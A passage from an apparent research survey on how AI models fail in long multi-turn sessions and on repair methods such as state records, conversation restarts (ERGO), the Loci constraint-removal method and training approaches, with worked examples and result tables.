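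Replies from models hosted by other companies are also hard to reproduce exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 of its replies. But local models aren't always repeatable. With randomness set to its minimum, one of Gonuguntla's two local models took different actions in more than 90 per cent of replays in which nothing had been changed. Researchers can still measure a model's success rate by continuing the session repeatedly, which is why ReplayRCA used five continuations of each kind.

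*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves every model reply and tool result, then plays back the ones a developer chooses while the rest of the agent runs with new code. On six recorded failures with simulated models, tests built this way failed on faulty code and passed on corrected code. The method works as long as the new code makes the same requests as the old, because the recording contains no responses to other requests.

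Re-running a conversation has the same limitation. In the budget session, most of the user's recorded messages up to turn 40 would still fit after a correction at turn 3, but the complaint about the refusal would not. A simulated user could write a different message, but the rest of the session would then depend partly on the simulation.

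## What prevents or repairs the damage?

After an investigator traces the wrong refusal to turn 3, the budget session still has to be repaired. Most remedies either change the text the model works from or train the model to better handle a history that contains errors.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it can lose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the task state outside the conversation | The need to continue from earlier replies | Anything the record has no place for | Building the record and checking each entry |
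| Dropping or condensing old replies | Errors in those replies | Correct work, such as a draft program | Little, and later requests get shorter |
| Restarting from a rewritten prompt | The whole earlier conversation | Details that the new prompt leaves out | Two extra model calls per restart |
| Removing single interpretations (Loci) | The interpretations most likely to be wrong | Correct interpretations removed by mistake | Questions to the user, and a list of everything the user might want |
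| Training | The tendency to build on bad text | Some ability on other tasks | A training run, and access to the model's parameters |

None of these corrects the environment state, such as a wrong entry in the company's accounts.

### A record outside the conversation

In Şenol's 100-turn sessions, models did far better when a correct summary of the current state replaced the history. But a program calculated that summary exactly, so Şenol treats the result as an upper reference for memory systems, not a deployable method. A real assistant has to build the summary from the user's messages, and something has to check each entry for misreadings.

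A small model can do worse when it has to write the record itself. *StateWise* describes conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, for example by asking for bullet points and later cancelling the request. Llama 3.1 8B followed 79 per cent of the rules in force when it replied directly. When it had to write out the current rules before each reply, it followed 59 per cent, and its written record was right 0.3 per cent of the time.

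Even a correct record can do harm if it names withdrawn rules. In a set of conversations that included unfamiliar kinds of rule, the same model kept following 13 per cent of withdrawn rules when it had no record. The figure was about the same (15 per cent) with a correct list of the rules in force, but 38 per cent when the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. This suggests that deleting an old value is safer than marking it as wrong. But a note naming the error helped in the grid-filling test by Pakhomov and colleagues, perhaps because the models were much stronger and the error was still in the grid.

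On familiar kinds of rule, after training to keep the record, the model wrote it correctly 92 per cent of the time, but it followed withdrawn rules 26 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent before. The researchers then trained it on pairs of its own replies, marking the reply that followed a withdrawn rule as worse, and the rate fell to 4 per cent. This second round of training also made the model do worse on some other instruction-following tests.

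### Fewer old replies

Li and colleagues removed all the assistant's earlier replies, which turned 51 per cent of failures into successes and 15 per cent of successes into failures. Programming tasks got worse on average. At those rates, removing the replies reduces failures overall only if the assistant originally fails more than about 22 per cent of the time.

Some requests also make no sense without the earlier reply. In one logged conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." The model needs its earlier list to identify that reference. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in its input. This kept over 99 per cent of the performance achieved with the full history while using 87 per cent of the tokens, but it did not improve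 the answers.

An agent's own failures can also guide what to keep in its context. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextEvo, a system that reconstructs what was in the model's context at important points in its runs and looks for information that was missing or buried. It tests a suspected cause by editing that context and comparing the model's next action with and without the edit. It then rewrites the rules for what enters the context and what stays there.

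Two rounds of changes raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores on three benchmarks by 4.6, 3.1 and 3.0 percentage points, measured on tasks held back from this process. The first round raised GPT-5.6 Luna's held-back score on one benchmark by 4.5 points but lowered its scores on the other two by 3.1 and 6.1. After the second round, Luna's overall scores were higher than at the start on all three benchmarks, but those scores include the tasks the system had learned from. The gains are small, and the best rules may depend on the model.

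### Restarting from a rewritten prompt

ERGO, the method from Khalid and colleagues that resets a conversation when token entropy jumps, has three steps:

1. The model receives all the user's messages so far and rewrites them as a single prompt.
2. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt without seeing the earlier conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and its answer.

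Khalid and colleagues used about 80 examples from arithmetic problems to set each model's threshold. They then tested five models, all now old, on five of the tasks that Laban and Hayashi had split into pieces. GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with ERGO and 51.4 without it. The model scored 66.3 when the last message repeated everything the user had said, and 79.2 when all the information came in one message.

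But the resets can't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o triggered about one reset for every 51 pieces of information, and an average task had about six pieces, so at most about one conversation in eight included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, the average score would have risen by only about 12 points, but it rose by 24. The 12-point limit is rough because the reset rate is an average over different tasks. The score without ERGO came from Laban and Hayashi's earlier runs, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for much of the rest.

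The rewriting step can also lose information. Llama 3.1 8B had trouble rewriting prompts that contained whole tables, and its score for writing captions fell from 13.3 to 12.3. ERGO rewrites only the user's messages, so it loses anything useful the assistant contributed.

A restart can repeat the original mistake, because the same model reads the same messages again. If the budget assistant misread 4,500 by chance, a second reading would probably be right. But if it wrote 5,400 in the new prompt, the error would be harder to correct, since the user's original figure would no longer be in the history. ERGO might never restart this session, because the replies after turn 3 are simple additions, which are unlikely to raise the model's uncertainty.

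### Finding the wrong interpretation with Loci

Loci, the repair method from Morosini and colleagues, tries to remove only the interpretations that are likely to be wrong. It treats each thing the user might want as a possible explanation of the failure. For example, if the user wanted flight B, every constraint that excludes flight B must have been a misinterpretation.

Suppose an assistant is choosing among six flights and has applied three constraints: the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be non-stop and cost under 300. The first constraint is wrong because the assistant misread "Not before 6 p.m.", as in the earlier flight example. Only flight A meets all three constraints, so the assistant proposes it, and the user rejects it.

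| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Constraints it breaks | Weight | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 p.m. | none | 250 | none | rejected | 0 |
| B | 7 p.m. | none | 240 | time | 0.081 | 24.3 |
| C | 8 p.m. | none | 260 | time | 0.081 | 24.3 |
| D | 9 p.m. | none | 280 | time | 0.081 | 24.3 |
| E | 3 p.m. | one | 220 | stops | 0.081 | 24.3 |
| F | 10 p.m. | none | 390 | time and price | 0.009 | 2.7 |

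To get these weights, let ℓ̃ᵢ(x) be 1 if flight x satisfies constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρ be the assumed chance that the assistant interprets any one message correctly. Flight x then receives a weight for each constraint:

Lᵢ(x) = ρ if ℓ̃ᵢ(x) = 1

Lᵢ(x) = (1 − ρ) × qᵢ(x) if ℓ̃ᵢ(x) = 0

Here qᵢ(x) reflects how likely this particular mistake would be if x were the flight the user wanted. The example uses ρ = 0.9 and sets every qᵢ(x) to 1, so a satisfied constraint contributes a factor of 0.9 and a broken one 0.1. Flight B breaks only the first constraint, so its weight is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081.

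Loci multiplies each flight's weights together, along with its prior probability p₀(x), which is the same for every flight here. Dividing by the total for all flights except the rejected one gives the probability that the user wants flight x:

b(x) = p₀(x) L₁(x) L₂(x) L₃(x) / (the sum of the same product over all the remaining flights)

The probability that interpretation i is wrong is the combined probability of the flights it excludes:

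cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) × [1 − ℓ̃ᵢ(x)]

The time constraint excludes flights B, C, D and F, so its score is 75.7 per cent. The constraint on stops scores 24.3 per cent and the price constraint 2.7 per cent. The scores add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one interpretation can be wrong at once, as would happen if the user wanted flight F.

Loci then compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, Loci keeps all the constraints and the conversation resumes. If it is above the upper threshold, Loci removes the constraint with that score without asking the user. If it is in between, Loci asks the user to confirm the constraint and removes it if the user says no. It then repeats this process for the next-highest score.

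With thresholds of 30 and 90 per cent, the assistant would ask whether the flight should leave before 6 p.m. After the user said no, it would drop that constraint and keep the other two because their scores are below 30 per cent. Flights B, C and D would then be available again. With an upper threshold of 70 per cent, Loci would drop the time constraint without asking. That saves a question, but by its own estimate Loci would discard a correct constraint about one time in four.

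The scores depend on the list of options as well as the conversation. If the timetable had three one-stop afternoon flights like E and only one evening flight like B, Loci would rank the constraint on stops as the most suspect, even though the user had said the same things.

### How well Loci works

Morosini and colleagues first tested the method on a version of Twenty Questions, in which an assistant identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. The software sometimes applied an answer to the wrong question, so the researchers knew which interpretations were wrong. At the highest error rate, a 50 per cent chance at each turn, failed games contained an average of 2.7 wrong interpretations. Loci ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74.4 per cent of these games.

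The best competing rule did so in 62.8 per cent. It counts how many items would become possible if each interpretation were the only wrong one. The two methods did about equally well at low error rates, so Loci's advantage comes mainly from games with several errors.

In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions, made its own mistakes and also played the user. The table gives the average number of exchanges needed to reach the right answer after a first failure.

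| Repair method | Twenty Questions, planted errors | 200 bird species, planted errors | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 |
| Check the latest interpretations first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 |
| Counting rule, always check | 13.5 | 23.8 | 21.0 |
| Loci, always check | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Loci, always remove | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 |
| Loci, keep, check or remove | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

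In free conversation, the full version of Loci needed 46 to 79 per cent fewer exchanges than the strongest competing method, depending on the subject. Part of this reduction came from removing some constraints without asking the user, which the strongest competitors were not allowed to do. When every method had to check with the user, Loci needed 35 to 50 per cent fewer exchanges. It also needed 41 per cent fewer on average than relying on Llama 3.1 8B's own diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

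Restarting was very inefficient in these games because the assistant had to gather everything again and could make new mistakes. It was much less of a problem in a test with hotel bookings and similar requests, where a few direct questions recovered the lost information. A restart took 3.2 exchanges in that test and Loci took 2.6, and always removing the suspect constraint worked even better.

These results assume that the user wants one fixed thing from a finite list and always answers checks reliably. A user who rejects a flight after changing their mind would mislead Loci. In the tests with planted errors, Loci also had access to the true error rate when it made repairs.

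In the budget session, finding the error depends on which possibilities are on the list. The assistant can't consider every possible ledger, but suppose it considers only slips that swap the first two digits of a recorded amount. The user insists that the 700 invoice fits, so the recorded total must be at least 500 too high. Only two swaps would explain that: 5,400 for 4,500 at turn 3, and 5,300 for 3,500 at turn 25. The assistant could then reread those two messages and find the error without asking the user.

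### Training on single-turn answers

If a model answers correctly when it gets everything in one message, those answers can be used to guide its training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* to reduce a model's tendency to continue its earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it, which they call contextual inertia.

To estimate how much this matters, they collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and kept only problems that the model solved more than 70 per cent of the time in a single message. GPT-4o sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the model carried forward an error from an earlier reply. In the second, the earlier replies looked correct but misled the model later. In the third, the earlier replies were good and the model went wrong in its last answer. The first two groups made up 70 to 90 per cent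 of the failures, depending on the model and task.

That estimate is probably too high for failures in general, because the selection removed problems that were hard in any format. It also depends on one model's reading of the record, since nobody re-ran these conversations with the earlier replies changed. In replays on other models, without the same selection, Li and colleagues rescued only about half of the failures.

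The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward has two parts:

R = R_v + αR_s

R_v is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_s, the single-turn anchor, measures how likely the original model would be to write the same answer if it had received all the user's information in one message. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

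R_s = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, R_s is √0.36, or 0.6. The factor α is small enough that a correct answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong one. An answer that makes sense only as a continuation of earlier mistakes gets a low R_s.

Chen and colleagues trained small models only on arithmetic conversations. The ordinary reinforcement learning in the table used the same kind of conversations but rewarded only correct answers.

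| Model and task | Before training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | With the anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic in pieces | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic with corrections | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, programming in pieces | 31.2 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic in pieces | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic with corrections | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
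| Qwen3 4B, programming in pieces | 37.0 | 47.2 | 55.2 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, most of the improvement came simply from training on conversations, and the anchor added little or nothing except on arithmetic problems given in pieces. The anchor made a larger difference for Qwen3 4B. The method can't help with problems that the model fails even when they are given in a single message, because the anchor is then no better than the conversation.

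In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also use a model's single-turn answers to teach it. They first train the model to wait or ask when information is missing, which makes it wait too often. They then train it to match, word by word, the probabilities it would assign if it had all the information in one message. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance on arithmetic. But waiting doesn't help the budget assistant, which has to approve or refuse each invoice as it arrives.

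### Training without resets between tasks

Agents usually train on one task at a time and start each with an empty history. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested agents in sessions that continue from task to task, as they do for many users. Agents worked through up to 20 personal-assistant tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, or up to 40 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in a single session. The tasks and grading were the same as in separate sessions.

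Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost as well as they did on separate tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 became less reliable on the programming tasks. Its average score fell by only 0.2 points, while the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

Agents also reused their earlier work without checking it. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks. Across the three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for runs using scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The tasks in the two groups may have differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

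Changing the size of the context window did not solve the problem. With a window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, all three models did worse on the programming sequences, scoring 4.3 to 15.1 points lower than on separate tasks. A window of 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and lowered accuracy on GAIA2 even when the tasks were separate.

Froger and colleagues therefore trained a model inside continuing sessions, a method they call sequential reinforcement learning. Each training example starts from a saved session of roughly 100,000 tokens, in which the model had succeeded at only about a quarter of its tasks. The model then works through six more tasks, and its reward for task i is

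Rᵢ = 0.85rᵢ + 0.15 × (the average of r over the later tasks),

where rᵢ is its score on task i. The last task counts only its own score. If the model scores 1 on the first task and an average of 0.4 on the other five, its reward for the first is 0.91. The second term rewards work that leaves the session in good shape for later tasks, but it added only a small gain.

The researchers trained Muse Glimmer 30B on personal-assistant tasks, then tested it on programming tasks that it had not trained on.

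| Training | Separate tasks (%) | One continuing session (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks, empty history | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long saved session | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, empty history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long saved session | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

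Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from training the model on tasks that followed a long and often unsuccessful history. Training it on six tasks in a row added less than a point of accuracy, but reduced the text it wrote by 21 to 41 per cent across all the tests. The fully trained model also tested its programs more often in continuing sessions, 2.7 times per task compared with about 1.1 before training.

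This is the most direct evidence that training can make a model more reliable in a session that already contains its own failures. The evidence comes from one model, which started with a much larger loss than the three leading models, so those three may have less to gain from training. Froger and colleagues also did not separate the effects of outdated beliefs, poor summaries and damaged files, so it is unclear which of these the trained model handles better.
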